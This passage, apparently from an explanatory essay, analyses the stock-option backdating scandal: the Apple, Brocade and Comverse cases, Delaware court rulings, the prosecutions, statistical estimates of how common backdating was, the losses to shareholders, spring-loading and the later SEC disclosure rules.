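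The August grant still had to be removed from the records. The draft minutes of the August board meeting, which the directors approved in November, mentioned the grant, but the version in Apple's minute book did not. Somebody had made a similar cut to the minutes of a committee meeting on 16 October. Together with Heinen's emails, the differences between the drafts and final versions were strong evidence of a cover-up.

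Share prices would have revealed little about this grant because it was a single award, with an exercise price 47 cents higher than the one the board had approved in August. The false date seems to have been meant mainly to replace the August date, which Apple had failed to report, with one at a similar price.

The board of Brocade Communications Systems, a network equipment company in San Jose, let the chief executive, Gregory Reyes, grant options to ordinary employees as the sole member of a committee. The SEC alleged that Stephanie Jensen, the head of human resources, or others gave him lists of up to three months of past share prices with the lowest close highlighted. Reyes then signed minutes recording a committee meeting on the chosen day. The committee had no other member who could dispute that date.

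New employees posed a problem because they could not plausibly receive options before they were hired. By the SEC's account, Jensen and her staff solved it by also falsifying offer letters and start dates. The SEC gave an example in a separate complaint against Michael Byrd, another Brocade executive. Minutes dated 30 October 2001 recorded that Richard Geruson had joined that day and received options at $24.20. In fact, Geruson turned down one job at Brocade in November 2001 and accepted a different one on 23 January 2002, so the date could be proved false without looking at share prices. Reyes signed the minutes around 6 February.

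Brocade's own inquiry began in late 2004 with a former employee who claimed to have received backdated options. The SEC later used price patterns as supporting evidence. In eight of the ten quarters up to October 2002, Brocade granted options at the lowest price of the quarter.

In a second pattern, from August 2003 to October 2004, Reyes made 32 grants, 19 of them priced at the lowest close of the week. If each date had been equally likely to fall on any of five trading days, about six would have hit the low, and the chance of 19 or more doing so would have been about 1 in 840,000. If every backdated grant landed on the week's low and a fifth of the honest ones did too, about 16 of the 32 were backdated, since 16 + 0.2 × 16 is roughly 19. The SEC named six dates and said there were at least that many. Documents are needed to identify the false grants, because the price pattern can only suggest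 how many there were.

These grants came after the two-day filing rule of 2002, but they went to ordinary employees, who did not have to file Form 4, so studies based on Form 4 could not have detected the backdating. The look-back shrank to about a week only because Reyes had begun granting options more often. As expected with a shorter look-back, the backdating was also worth less. Brocade's second restatement, which covered grants from August 2003 to November 2004, added only $0.9 million of expense.

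### Why auditors and directors missed or accepted it

An option granted at the money produced no expense, so the accounts contained nothing unusual for an auditor to question. Auditors could still check that the documents agreed with one another, but the people falsifying them had made sure that they did. Apple's auditors, KPMG, received the minutes of the invented October meeting, the false certificate and the altered August minutes. Brocade's finance staff checked new employees' grants against their offer letters, but both records came from Jensen's department, so the check was not independent.

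Starting in 1999, Comverse executives Alexander and Kreinberg also had options granted to invented employees, so that they could later give the options to real employees without asking the committee. For one grant, the assistant made up at least 35 names and listed the assistant's own home address for all of them. When the auditors, Deloitte & Touche, asked for a printout of option grants, Kreinberg had the assistant remove the page for this secret account.

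In March 2006, with the Journal asking questions and an internal investigation coming, Kreinberg changed the secret options' cancellation date in the option software. He then changed it back, but realized the software would show that somebody had opened the account that month. The SEC alleged that he asked the assistant to alter every other account so that they would all show the same access date.

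That same week, Kreinberg told a Deloitte partner that a former finance chief had picked the grant dates by spotting dips in the share price, and had phoned each committee member for approval the same day. Sorin gave the partner a similar account. ACS had also attributed the timing of Jeffrey Rich's grants to dips. At Comverse, emails ruled out that explanation by showing that the dates were chosen weeks afterwards.

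Some of Brocade's finance staff knew about the backdating or saw signs of it. In April 2001, the incoming finance chief, Antonio Canova, saw an email in which a manager wrote that the option price was "usually the lowest closing price" since the last round of grants. The SEC alleged that instead of investigating, Canova had Jensen warn the manager not to say such things. According to the federal appeals court opinion in *United States v. Reyes* (Schroeder, 2009), Brocade's controller, Bob Bossi, knew about the backdating, complained about one employee's options and eventually resigned. A former human resources employee later testified that he had been told not to discuss backdating by email, to avoid leaving an "audit trail".

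In October 1999, Reyes said that he had awarded options months earlier but that the paperwork had "fallen through the cracks". Byrd, who was Brocade's finance chief before Canova, replied that Reyes "needs to give us a note" confirming it. The SEC alleged that Byrd never checked whether the claim was true, even though emails showed that nobody had yet settled the number of options. Under the accounting rule, the unsettled number meant that the grant could not have been final months earlier.

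Directors often saw little more than a list of grants. Comverse's committee members generally heard of a grant only when the forms were on their way, and they looked mainly at the total and the executives' shares of it. But the forms they signed carried a date several weeks old. Apple's directors had clearer notice. On 19 December 2001, the chair of the compensation committee emailed the whole board that Jobs's grant would be dated 19 October, adding that he had told Heinen in advance "to be certain we were conforming to all legal requirements/guidelines". He evidently regarded the date as a detail for the lawyer to approve. Directors who thought this way could accept a false date without realizing that it created an expense.

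### How Delaware judges treated a pattern in share prices

A shareholder who thinks directors have harmed a company can sue them on its behalf, but must normally ask the board to act first. Delaware's courts waive that step if the shareholder gives specific facts that cast doubt on the board's ability to judge the matter fairly. At this stage the shareholder cannot yet use the lawsuit to demand the company's emails, so the suit may be dismissed unless the court accepts a price pattern as a specific fact.

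In February 2007, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled in *Ryan v. Gifford* (Chandler, 2007) that statistical evidence could support a shareholder's claim of backdating. The case concerned nine grants that the chip maker Maxim Integrated Products had made to its founder and chief executive, John Gifford, between 1998 and 2002. Walter Ryan, the shareholder who sued, relied on an analysis by the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which found that Maxim's shares rose by an average of 14% in the 20 days after grants to management. Merrill expressed this as 243% a year and compared it with a normal return of 29% a year, or about 1.6% over 20 days.

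The directors objected that Ryan had nothing but "statistical abstractions". Chandler answered that a court "need not be blind to probability" and could reasonably infer deliberate manipulation rather than extraordinary luck. He also considered that Maxim made grants at irregular times, that its option plans required it to grant options at the market price, and that it claimed in public filings to have followed those plans. Three of the six directors sat on the committee that had approved the grants. Chandler reasoned that committee members should know both the date on a grant and the day they approve it, so he saw no need for separate evidence that they knew about any backdating.

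The inference was reasonable for an early ruling, but the statistics were weaker than they sound. Ryan chose which grants to challenge, so it is not surprising that they all fell at low points. Chandler did not say how many other grants Gifford had received or how they were timed. Merrill's average is better evidence if it covered all of management's grants. Spring-loading was another possible explanation, besides luck and false dates, because it could have made the shares rise after a correctly dated grant. Merrill took no position on whether Maxim had backdated.

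Under Chandler's ruling, Ryan would still have to prove at trial that backdating was more likely than not, and even then the directors could try to show that the grants had been fair to the company. Chandler also dismissed the claims over seven of the nine grants that formed the pattern, because Ryan had owned Maxim shares only since April 2001. Ryan could seek a remedy only for the other two.

The directors also argued that the three-year time limit had run out, since Merrill had used only public information that Ryan could have analyzed himself. Chandler rejected this argument, holding that shareholders could rely on a company's filings and did not have to perform "complicated statistical analysis" to find out whether the dates were false. The suit later settled, so no trial tested the pattern's strength as proof.

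Four months later, another Delaware judge dismissed a suit in which the evidence of backdating was much stronger. The networking company Sycamore had largely admitted in its filings that it had backdated grants to ordinary employees, and the shareholder who sued had an internal memo about altering the dates of six of them. But in *Desimone v. Barrows*, Strine (2007) found nothing to suggest that the directors knew. Sycamore's plans allowed executives to make employee grants without involving the board, and the shareholder himself alleged that one executive had hidden the practice from the directors. For larger grants to officers, the shareholder conceded that he could not claim in good faith that the compensation committee had knowingly approved false dates.

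The two rulings are consistent because in both cases the judge needed a reason to think the directors themselves were involved, and even conclusive proof of false dates does not provide one. In September 2007, the same court let another backdating suit proceed, following Chandler's reasoning and distinguishing the Sycamore case, according to Delaware Litigation's *Stock Option Claims Allowed to Proceed and DGCL Section 327 Addressed* (2007).

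### Investigations, settlements and trials

The number of companies under suspicion grew quickly. In July 2006, when Reyes became the first chief executive to face criminal charges over option grants, the Associated Press reported that more than 55 companies were under investigation. By late January 2007, according to Chandler, law firms' lists of companies facing lawsuits or investigations had between 120 and 170 names. Some of the companies listed had not been shown to have done anything wrong.

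Internal investigations at two of the companies in the Journal's ranking supported the reporters' suspicions. ACS announced in November 2006 that executives had used hindsight to choose favorable grant dates, which undercut the explanation that Rich's dates were "blind luck". Its chief executive and finance chief resigned. UnitedHealth's chief executive, William McGuire, left after a similar finding. In December 2007, without admitting wrongdoing, he agreed to settlements worth about $468 million, mostly in pay and options that he returned to the company. UnitedHealth agreed in 2008 to pay shareholders $895 million.

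Apple restated its accounts in December 2006 for 6,428 grants with wrong dates, adding $105 million of expense. The two executive grants from 2001 made up more than a third of that expense. The SEC did not charge Apple, citing its cooperation. Heinen settled for $2.2 million and Anderson for $3.5 million, and the authorities never charged Jobs, according to the ABA Journal. Apple's investigation concluded that Jobs had not appreciated the accounting consequences of favorable grant dates. But according to Fortune's *SEC sees Apple backdating as one woman fraud spree* (2007), Anderson's lawyer said that Anderson had explained them to Jobs in January 2001.

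Kreinberg and Sorin of Comverse pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2006. Sorin also accepted a ban on serving as an officer or director and paid more than $3 million, according to the SEC's *Jacob (“Kobi”) Alexander, David Kreinberg, and William F. Sorin* (2007). Alexander went to Namibia, where police arrested him, and fought extradition for years. He settled with the SEC in 2010, returned to the United States in 2016 and pleaded guilty to securities fraud. A judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison in 2017.

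At the first of Reyes's two trials, in 2007, a jury convicted him of securities fraud, falsifying records, misleading auditors and conspiracy, and the judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison and a $15 million fine. His main defense was that he had signed the backdated grants without meaning to deceive anyone, because he trusted the finance department to account for them. The prosecutor told the jury that the finance department did not know about the backdating, despite knowing that senior finance staff had told the FBI they did. The appeals court reversed the conviction in August 2009. It upheld Jensen's conviction for falsifying records but sent her four-month sentence back to the trial judge.

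At the second trial, in early 2010, Reyes admitted the backdating but denied knowing that the accounts were wrong. The jury acquitted him of conspiracy and convicted him on the other counts. He received 18 months in prison and another $15 million fine. The appeals court upheld the sentence in *United States v. Reyes* (Smith, 2011).

Because the false dates had been admitted, prosecutors had to show what Reyes knew, and a calculation showing that the dates were not random would have added nothing. They cited the instruction to avoid an audit trail and testimony from three more human resources employees who had thought the practice improper. An attorney who had investigated Brocade for the company testified that Reyes had told him he never backdated options. Prosecutors supported this testimony with press releases from Reyes's first lawyer and Reyes's formal answer to the SEC, which also denied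 backdating.

Reyes also argued that the missing expense could not have mattered to investors because it involved no cash. Smith rejected this, noting that Brocade had reported profits in 2001 and 2002 when, according to the prosecution's evidence, it should have reported losses. Two investors had testified that they sold their shares when they learned of the restatement.

Other prosecutions failed. In October 2008, a San Francisco jury acquitted Kent Roberts, the former general counsel of the security software company McAfee, of fraud over option grants. In December 2009, a federal judge in California dismissed the backdating charges against Henry Nicholas, a co-founder of the chip maker Broadcom, and William Ruehle, its former finance chief. The judge found that prosecutors had intimidated witnesses who could have helped the defense. He also threw out the guilty plea of the other co-founder,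 Henry Samueli, who had admitted lying to the SEC. Broadcom had already restated its accounts by more than $2 billion to correct for wrongly dated options.

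## How common backdating was and what it cost

Investigators mostly examined companies already under suspicion, so nobody could tell from the number of cases how common backdating was. In a 2009 study, Heron and Lie used share prices to estimate how widespread it was. They examined 39,888 grants that 7,774 companies made to their chief executives, presidents or board chairs between January 1996 and the start of December 2005. For each grant, they subtracted the share's return over the 20 days up to the grant date from its return over the 20 trading days after it.

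### Estimating the fraction of manipulated grants

If a company sets a grant date honestly, this difference should be negative about as often as it is positive. If the company picks a low point afterwards, the price has usually fallen before the date and risen after it, so the difference is positive. Heron and Lie assumed that a fraction p of all grants were manipulated and that every one of these had a positive difference, while the honest grants split evenly. The fraction of negative differences, q, is then

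q = 0.5 × (1 − p), which gives p = 1 − 2q.

In the data q was 43.2%, so p = 1 − 0.864 = 13.6%, or about 5,400 grants. For example, out of 1,000 grants, 432 would have negative differences. All 432 must be honest, and another 432 honest grants should have positive differences. That makes 864 honest grants and leaves 136 manipulated ones. The 568 grants with positive differences include those 136, so a grant with a positive difference has only about a one in four chance of having been manipulated.

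The authors then concentrated on unscheduled grants made at the money, where companies had both the opportunity and the motive to choose a date.

| Grants | Number | Estimated fraction manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39,888 | 13.6% |
| Within a day of the previous year's date | 4,134 | 0.9% |
| Unscheduled and at the money | 20,322 | 18.9% |
| – dated before 29 August 2002 | 13,828 | 23.0% |
| – dated from 29 August 2002 | 6,494 | 10.0% |
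| – – filed within two business days | 5,002 | 7.0% |
| – – filed later | 1,492 | 19.9% |

The estimated share of manipulated grants fell by more than half after the two-day filing rule took effect, while the V-shaped pattern in returns shrank by almost 80%. Heron and Lie concluded that companies were manipulating fewer grants and gaining less from each one.

Before the rule, the estimate was 32.0% at technology companies and 20.1% elsewhere. It was 29.0% at companies whose daily stock volatility exceeded 5% and 13.6% at those where it was below 3%, as one would expect if companies backdated more when there was more to gain. The estimate was 15.4% at companies worth over $1 billion and 23.1% at those worth less than $100 million.

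### Why the estimate could be too low or too high

The formula assumes that every manipulated grant has a positive difference, which cannot be quite true. Suppose a share price has risen for two months, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the company dates a grant to the middle of that period. The options are in the money from the start, but the return before the stated date is higher than the return after it, so the formula treats the grant as honest. If a fraction s of manipulated grants have positive differences, the formula becomes

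p = (1 − 2q) ÷ (2s − 1).

With s = 90%, the overall estimate rises from 13.6% to 17%.

The 20-day window adds to this problem, especially when a company backdates by only a day or two. For grants filed on the second day, the estimate was 9.9% with 20-day returns and 11.8% with two-day returns. For 38% of all grants, the exercise price matched neither the closing price on the grant date nor the one on the day before, so the researchers may have centered the window on the wrong day and missed some manipulation.

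Honest grants may not split evenly between positive and negative differences either. When Heron and Lie replaced each grant date with a random one several months away, only 48% of the differences were positive. If 52% of honest grants have negative differences, p is 1 − 0.432 ÷ 0.52, or about 17%.

The method could also overestimate backdating, mainly because it counts anything that makes prices rise more after grants than before them, including spring-loading and granting options after a price fall. Heron and Lie thought these effects were minor because their estimate was only 0.3% for grants filed within one day. Companies could hardly have backdated those grants but could still have spring-loaded them.

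That is good evidence, but companies that file within a day may also be unusually careful about other things. Sen found that shares beat comparable ones by about 1% in the month after a company filed an unexpected grant. By a rough calculation, at a daily volatility of 4%, a rise of that size would add about three percentage points to the estimate even if no dates were false. Some known biases therefore make the estimate too high, but more of them make it too low.

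### Grants at the lowest price of the month

In *Lucky CEOs*, Bebchuk, Grinstein and Peyer (2006) used a simpler measure. They ranked the stock price on each grant date against all the prices in that calendar month, and called a grant "lucky" if its price was the lowest. Their sample had 19,036 grants at about 6,000 companies, according to The D&O Diary's *options backdating web notes* (2006).

In *Insider Luck*, published in Harvard Magazine, Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk reported that 12% of unscheduled, at-the-money grants to chief executives fell on the day with the month's lowest price, and 4% on the day with the highest. A month has about 21 trading days, so a random date would hit the low a little less than 5% of the time, or slightly more often if days that tie for the lowest price all count. Bebchuk and his co-authors attributed about 1,150 of these "lucky" grants, roughly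 half, to opportunistic timing. The share of lucky grants fell from 15% before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to 8% after it.

Outside directors, who were supposed to keep executives' pay in check, also received well-timed options. In *Lucky CEOs and Lucky Directors*, Bebchuk, Grinstein and Peyer report that about 9% of some 29,000 awards to outside directors were lucky, and they attribute about 800 of these to opportunistic timing. They also report that directors' awards were suspiciously well timed even when executives received nothing on the same day, which suggests that directors were not just included in grants timed for executives. A chief executive's grant was more likely to be lucky if the directors received options on the same date.

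Spring-loading could also produce too many lucky grants, but Bebchuk gave three reasons for thinking that backdating accounted for much of the excess:

- Companies chose the lowest-priced day much more often than the second-lowest, even when the two prices were less than 1% apart. Someone who expects good news cannot time a grant that finely, but someone with a list of past prices can.
- Grants were less often lucky if the company reported them in the same month. Spring-loading does not depend on a delay in reporting.
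- Companies also favored days when a fall in the whole market had lowered their share price. This is Lie's argument from market returns, applied to price ranks.

The choice between nearly equal prices is the most telling of these results because it is very hard to explain by inside knowledge. Like Lie's argument, though, it does not rule out forward-dating.

### How many companies took part

Heron and Lie estimated that 29.2% of companies had manipulated at least one grant to a top executive. Bebchuk and colleagues estimated that about 12%, or 720 companies, had manipulated a grant so that it fell on the lowest price of the calendar month. The two estimates can both be right, because a company can manipulate a grant date without hitting the month's lowest price.

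Suppose a company decides on 10 March to make a grant, looks back over three weeks of prices, and backdates the grant to 24 February, the day with the lowest price in that period. If the price was lower still on 3 February, the grant does not count as lucky, because it was priced above the month's low. Apple's grant dated 17 January 2001 would not count either, for the same reason.

The gap is similar for individual grants. If the 18.9% estimate for unscheduled, at-the-money grants applied to Bebchuk's sample, about 3,600 of its grants would have been manipulated. The 1,150 opportunistic grants at the month's low are about a third of that number. Bebchuk estimated that another 550 or so grants at the second- or third-lowest price were also opportunistically timed, which brings the total to almost half. The rest could have been dated to other low points or reflect practices that only Heron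 and Lie's method counts, such as granting options shortly before a rise (spring-loading).

The 29.2% figure is less secure than the estimates for grants. To get it, Heron and Lie averaged the return differences for each company and applied the same formula to the averages. The companies had about five grants each. One that backdated a single grant could easily have a negative average, and the formula would miss it. But averaging also cancels much of the random noise, so a slight upward tendency from other causes raises the estimate more. The 1% rise that adds three points to the estimate for single grants would add about seven to an estimate based on averages of five.

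Both estimates far exceed the number of companies that came under scrutiny. By March 2007, the research firm Glass Lewis had counted 257 that had announced internal reviews or faced federal investigations. That is just over a third of Bebchuk's 720 companies and about a ninth of the 2,270 implied by Heron and Lie's estimate. The proportion of backdaters caught was probably lower, since some of the 257 may have done nothing wrong and others had misdated only ordinary employees' grants. Heron and Lie expected that most of the companies involved would never be identified.

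### What executives gained and shareholders lost

According to estimates in Harvard Magazine, backdating a grant to the lowest price of the month gave a chief executive an average gain of more than 20% of the grant's reported value and raised reported pay for the year by more than 10%.

Narayanan and colleagues compared executives' gains from backdating with shareholders' losses, using companies on a Wall Street Journal list from September 2006. They did not know which grants had false dates, so they estimated the most that executives could have gained. They assumed that 80 companies had backdated every grant from 2000 to 2004 for which backdating would have been profitable, and tried look-back periods from 5 to 90 trading days. The highest total was $200 million, or $2.5 million per company over five years, an average of $500,000 per company each year.

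This maximum looks too low. The researchers valued the options with the Black-Scholes formula, which estimates what an option is worth before anyone knows the future share price. Under this formula, lowering the exercise price by a dollar raises the option's estimated value by less than a dollar. CNNMoney's *Backdating* (2006) gives an example from the Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest in which lowering the exercise price from $20 to $19 raised an option's value by only 25 cents, from $13.06 to $13.31. Kasznik had used a much higher figure of 68 cents for grants from the 1990s.

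The discount counts for even less in the calculation by Narayanan and colleagues. They assumed that the options would run for their full life, usually about ten years, and that the stock would stay as volatile as it was in the 90 days before the grant. That volatility averaged 88% a year before the two-day rule and 63% after it. At those averages, a dollar off the exercise price adds only about 7 cents to an option's value under their formula before the rule, and about 15 cents after it. Counting every dollar of discount in full would raise the maximum gain to very roughly $27 million per company.

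The fall in share prices cost shareholders far more than that. Shares of 84 companies fell by an average of 7% relative to the market over the 21 trading days around the first news that the company had backdated options or was under federal investigation. The average loss in market value was $389 million. Shares fell at 63 of the 84, and Vitesse Semiconductor, one of the companies in the Journal's original article, lost 58%.

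About six of the seven percentage points came in the ten days before the news. Narayanan and colleagues suspected that insiders or hedge funds had heard in advance and sold. But some of the early selling could have been a response to public information, because they did not count a company's announcement of an internal review as the first news. Bernile and Jarrell (2009), in *The impact of the options backdating scandal on shareholders*, found that such an announcement was typically the first event in a company's case.

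### Why share prices fell

Larry Ribstein, a law professor at the University of Illinois, doubted that backdating itself had caused the losses. In *Lucky CEOs and Directors* (2006), he objected that an earlier version of the study, which had reported an 8% fall, compared the companies with the whole market and so did not allow for events in particular industries. He thought investors were mainly worried about punishment, particularly by the press. In *Backdating did harm investors* (2006), Bill Sjostrom took the same result as evidence of harm, arguing that investors had lost confidence in the companies' managers and internal controls. But he agreed that the media frenzy and the expected cost of investigations had made the fall worse.

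The direct costs were too small to explain a typical fall of 7%. Bernile and Jarrell tallied them for 129 accused companies. The largest disclosed bill for lawyers and accountants was Mercury Interactive's $70 million, or 1.7% of its market value before the scandal. Typical damages in the few class actions that had settled were about 1.5% of market value, and SEC fines averaged 0.16% at the eight companies that paid them. A company that bore all three costs at these levels would have lost about 3.4%, and most companies paid much less. Restatements cut past earnings by an average of $122.4 million, but this accounting expense took no cash out of the company.

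Bernile and Jarrell concluded that investors had lost trust in the managers. Losses were larger at companies whose grant dates were less likely to be random and at those with larger restatements. Once the researchers controlled for how guilty a company looked, government investigations and delisting notices did not explain any more of the losses. At companies that had been performing badly, losses were smaller when the implicated managers were likely to leave. Share prices stayed down for several weeks, according to *Backdate Update*, a summary from the employee-ownership organization NCEO.

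Other evidence is ambiguous. *Stock market reactions to regulatory investigations*, a study of 245 companies, found that share prices fell modestly after news of internal investigations, more after SEC probes and most after Justice Department investigations. Either fear of punishment or prosecutors choosing the worst cases would produce this order. *Option grant backdating investigations and capital market discipline* (Carow, Heron and colleagues, 2009) examined companies that a statistical model identified as likely backdaters but that were not publicly under investigation. Their shares performed much like those of the investigated companies in the months after the Journal's article. The companies not under investigation had no investigation to pay for, although their investors may have expected one.

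Even if lost trust explains most of the fall, the $389 million is not simply the damage done by backdating. If the managers had been untrustworthy all along, the shares had been overpriced, and the news corrected the price. Shareholders who had bought at the inflated price lost money, but those who had sold to them had gained.

### Was it a harmless breach of accounting rules?

Ribstein thought backdating revealed little about how well companies were run, though he did not excuse it. He mainly argued that it simplified pay negotiations. When a share price is volatile, nobody can know in advance what an at-the-money grant will be worth on the grant date. With backdating, a company could instead decide how much to pay and then look for an exercise price that delivered that amount. On this view, the executive would have received the same total pay without backdating, and only the accounting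 was wrong.

Ribstein did not think that was very serious either. Companies disclosed the exercise price and the number of options, so investors could work out the options' value. Experts still disagreed about whether options should count as an expense, and he suggested that companies might have given the accounting rules "somewhat less moral authority than the Ten Commandments". Grundfest pointed out that accounting correctly for in-the-money options could be extremely difficult, since a company might have to recalculate the expense every quarter.

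Bebchuk and colleagues found that executives with lucky grants also received more pay in other forms, after allowing for company size, performance, the executive's time in the job and other influences on pay. If backdating had been a substitute for other pay, they would be expected to have received less. Ribstein had rightly objected to an earlier version of this finding that it does not show what the same executives would have earned without backdating. A powerful chief executive might have obtained high pay in other ways.

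The choice of dates is harder to reconcile with Ribstein's theory. A company aiming for a particular amount of pay would need a particular exercise price, or could adjust the number of options to suit whatever price it had. Either way, it would have no reason to prefer the lowest price of the month to one less than 1% higher. Ribstein observed that companies were blatantly choosing the date with the lowest price, and took this as a sign that they did not think they had anything to hide.

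Bebchuk and colleagues also compared grants to the same chief executive at the same company and found that a grant was more likely to be lucky in months when the lowest price was further below the typical one. Chance would not produce this, because a random date is no more likely to hit the low in a volatile month than in a calm one. Companies evidently backdated when it paid best rather than routinely. Lucky grants were also more common where most directors were not independent or the chief executive had served a long time. An independent compensation committee made no difference by itself, but one that included a large outside shareholder did.

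Ribstein thought long-serving chief executives might simply be successful and have the bargaining power to secure high pay. That could explain their own grants, but not why the directors' options were also well timed.

Later events also suggest that backdating was harmful. Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett studied chief executives whose option grants appeared to be backdated. While investors were optimistic, they seem not to have penalized these executives. In the downturn that followed, the executives were more likely than others to lose their jobs, and their companies were more likely to fall dramatically in value. Part of that difference may arise because backdating was most common at companies with volatile share prices, and volatile shares are also the most likely to collapse.

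## Option, exercise and gift timing after the scandal

By the end of 2006, a false grant date was harder to hide and less useful. The accounting standard of December 2004 made companies record an expense even for at-the-money options. Section 409A, a tax provision from the same year, imposed an extra 20% tax on executives whose options were in the money at grant. In August 2006 the SEC began requiring proxy statements to give the grant date of each award to a top executive and, if different, the date the board or committee acted, which earlier filings had left out.

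Many companies also began granting options on dates fixed well in advance. Nobody can backdate such a grant, but executives know months ahead which day's share price will matter.

### Price falls before scheduled grants

Aboody and Kasznik suspected in 2000 that executives managed the news around scheduled grants, but their one-week definition of "scheduled" could have included backdated grants. Robert Daines of Stanford and Grant McQueen and Robert Schonlau of Brigham Young University re-examined the question in *Right on Schedule*, using grants made after the scandal. Andrews (2018) reports in *How CEOs Reinvented the Dating Game Scandal in Stock Options* that they examined 1,500 companies.

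Where the chief executive's award was larger than the median, the shares returned 1.9% less than those of comparable companies in the 90 days before the grant and 1.1% more in the 90 days after it. (Andrews gives these as figures for the average company.) Both differences were larger, at −3.5% and 3.4%, at companies that were hard to value, such as fast-growing technology firms, where a forecast from management can change investors' minds.

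Daines and his colleagues found several ways in which executives appeared to have lowered the price:

- Companies must announce important developments between quarterly reports on a form called an 8-K. At companies that granted many options, these announcements tended to push the share price down before the grant and up after it.
- Companies' forecasts of their own earnings followed the same pattern.
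- Accounting choices moved profit from the quarter before the grant to the quarter after it.
- Some companies seem to have changed the business itself, by spending more on research before the grant or putting off strategic investments until afterwards.

A company that awards a fixed dollar value of options has to grant more of them when its share price has dropped, which could explain part of the fall before large awards. It would not explain why the shares recover after the grant, or why the news improves at the same time.

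*CEO Stock Option Timing and the Positivity of Information Releases* (University of South Carolina, 2019) found a similar change in the wording of press releases, which became less positive in the six weeks before chief executives received options, especially if the executives were underpaid. Weak business could also make press releases less positive, but it would not explain why the effect was stronger for underpaid executives.

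Drange and Price, reporting for Business Insider, found that some companies' share prices dipped before scheduled grants and rose afterwards. Schonlau analyzed their data and told them there was "no way this pattern is an accident". Because he co-wrote the 2018 study, his opinion is weaker confirmation than an independent researcher's would be.

Daines and his colleagues put the average gain at just over $100,000 per chief executive. For the executive in the earlier examples, with 100,000 options on a $30 share, a 1.9% lower exercise price is worth at most $57,000. Being able to choose any price from the last 20 days was worth about $273,000 at a daily volatility of 3%. Daines nevertheless thought the new practice might be worse than backdating, because it "distorts stock prices for months" and rewards executives for delaying good projects. Shareholders who sell during the dip also lose money,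 which backdating would not have caused.

In *A Proposal to End Executive Manipulations of Incentive Compensation*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, S. Burcu Avci, Cindy Schipani and Nejat Seyhun of the University of Michigan proposed that companies spread each executive's options evenly over every trading day of the year. Suppose a company holds its share price 2% too low for 60 of the year's 250 trading days. A single grant in that period gets the full 2% discount, but the average exercise price of daily grants falls by only 2% × 60 ÷ 250, or about 0.5%. Backdating would gain nothing because there would be no grant date to choose. The drawback is that each executive would have about 250 exercise prices per year.

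### Spring-loading in the courts and the accounts

Since the 1960s, executives who accept options while hiding good news from their own board have had a weak legal position. Sen recounts how Texas Gulf Sulphur made a major mineral find in Canada in 1963. Its executives kept the find quiet while the company bought the surrounding land, and meanwhile they accepted options from a board that did not know about it. In 1968 a federal appeals court agreed with the SEC that this was insider trading.

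Grants by a board that does know are a harder case. Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner and now the agency's chairman, defended such grants in July 2006. He argued that directors who expect the share price to rise can grant fewer options for the same effect, and asked, "Who are we to second-guess that decision?" In its disclosure rules the following month, the SEC took no position on whether companies should time grants this way, but it required them to disclose any such practice.

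Delaware's Court of Chancery was less tolerant. On the day Chandler let the Maxim backdating suit proceed, he also ruled on a suit against the meat company Tyson Foods, whose compensation committee had repeatedly granted options shortly before good news. In one instance, the announcement came a day later. Chandler held that spring-loading could breach the directors' duty of loyalty if the options came under a plan that shareholders had approved, and if the directors

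1. had inside information that would soon move the share price, and
2. granted the options intending to get around the plan's limits on the exercise price.

He objected to the deception. He found it hard to see how a loyal director could call an option "market rate" while knowing that it "would quickly be worth much more". So a company that told its shareholders what it was doing would probably have been safe. Grant & Eisenhofer's *Option Backdating and Spring Loading*, from a law firm that represents shareholders, condemns the manipulation more strongly, as "an illegal transfer of assets" from the company.

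Sen's results support Chandler's view of spring-loading over Atkins's. If boards had been spring-loading grants for the shareholders' benefit, publicity would have given them no reason to stop, yet the unusual returns after grant filings almost disappeared once the press began covering option timing in March 2006. Good news followed both before and after that date when chief executives exercised options and kept the shares, so executives had not lost their ability to anticipate news.

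Spring-loading also understated the cost of the options, because companies estimate an option's value from the share price on the grant date, before that price reflects the good news. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 120, issued in November 2021, the SEC's accounting staff gave the example of a company that signs a major contract after the market closes and makes an unusual grant to its executives before announcing the contract the next morning. The staff considered the closing price too low to use without an adjustment.

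Suppose the shares close at $30, the company expects the news to raise the price to $33, and each $1 increase in the share price adds $0.80 to an option's estimated value. The adjustment raises the expense for 100,000 options by $3 × 0.80 × 100,000, or $240,000. The executives' exercise price is still $30. The bulletin increased the reported expense of spring-loaded options but did not forbid them.

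In December 2022 the SEC adopted Item 402(x), a disclosure rule on grant timing. It requires a company to describe how it decides when to grant options, whether it takes inside information into account, and whether it has timed announcements to affect the value of executives' pay (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). WTW's *New SEC proposal focuses insider trading option grant practices* (2022) says the proposal "came a bit from left field" because no serving commissioner had publicly raised the issue.

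A company must also list in a table any option it granted to a top executive from four business days before to one business day after it filed a quarterly or annual report, or an 8-K with important inside information. The table must show how much the share price changed when the news came out. If a company filed its results on Thursday 6 November 2025, the table would cover grants from Friday 31 October to Friday 7 November.

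A grant on 30 October would not appear in the table, however good the results. The price movements that Daines and his colleagues found also built up over months, so a table covering about a week will miss most of them. The written description covers the longer period, but it relies on companies to admit manipulating their announcements. The rule also leaves out grants of shares, even though an executive who is due a fixed dollar amount in shares receives more of them when the price is low.

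### Option exercises dated for tax reasons

An option exercise also has a date, and before August 2002 an executive could wait until the tenth day of the following month to report the exercise. Whether the executive benefits from a high or low share price on the transaction date depends on the type of transaction, so researchers could predict a different price pattern for each type.

| Transaction | Price that suits the insider | Pattern if the date is picked afterwards |
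|---|---|---|
| Option grant | Low, for a lower exercise price | Fall, then rise |
| Exercise, keeping the shares | Low, for less taxable income | Fall, then rise |
| Exercise, paying the company in shares | High, because fewer shares cover the bill | Rise, then fall |
| Gift to charity | High, for a larger tax deduction | Rise, then fall |

With an ordinary executive option, the gain at exercise is taxed as salary. Any later rise in the share price is a capital gain, taxed at a lower rate if the executive keeps the shares for more than a year. In 2000 the top federal rates were 39.6% on salary and 20% on these long-term gains.

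Suppose an executive exercised 100,000 options in that year when the share price was $33, but reported a date two weeks earlier, when it was $30. Taxable pay falls by $300,000, which saves the executive $118,800 at once. If the executive later sells the shares, the $300,000 is taxed as a capital gain, and the $60,000 tax reduces the saving to $58,800. But the company can deduct only what the executive reports as pay, so it loses a $300,000 deduction. At the 35% corporate rate of the time, that costs shareholders $105,000, which is more than the executive's $58,800 saving.

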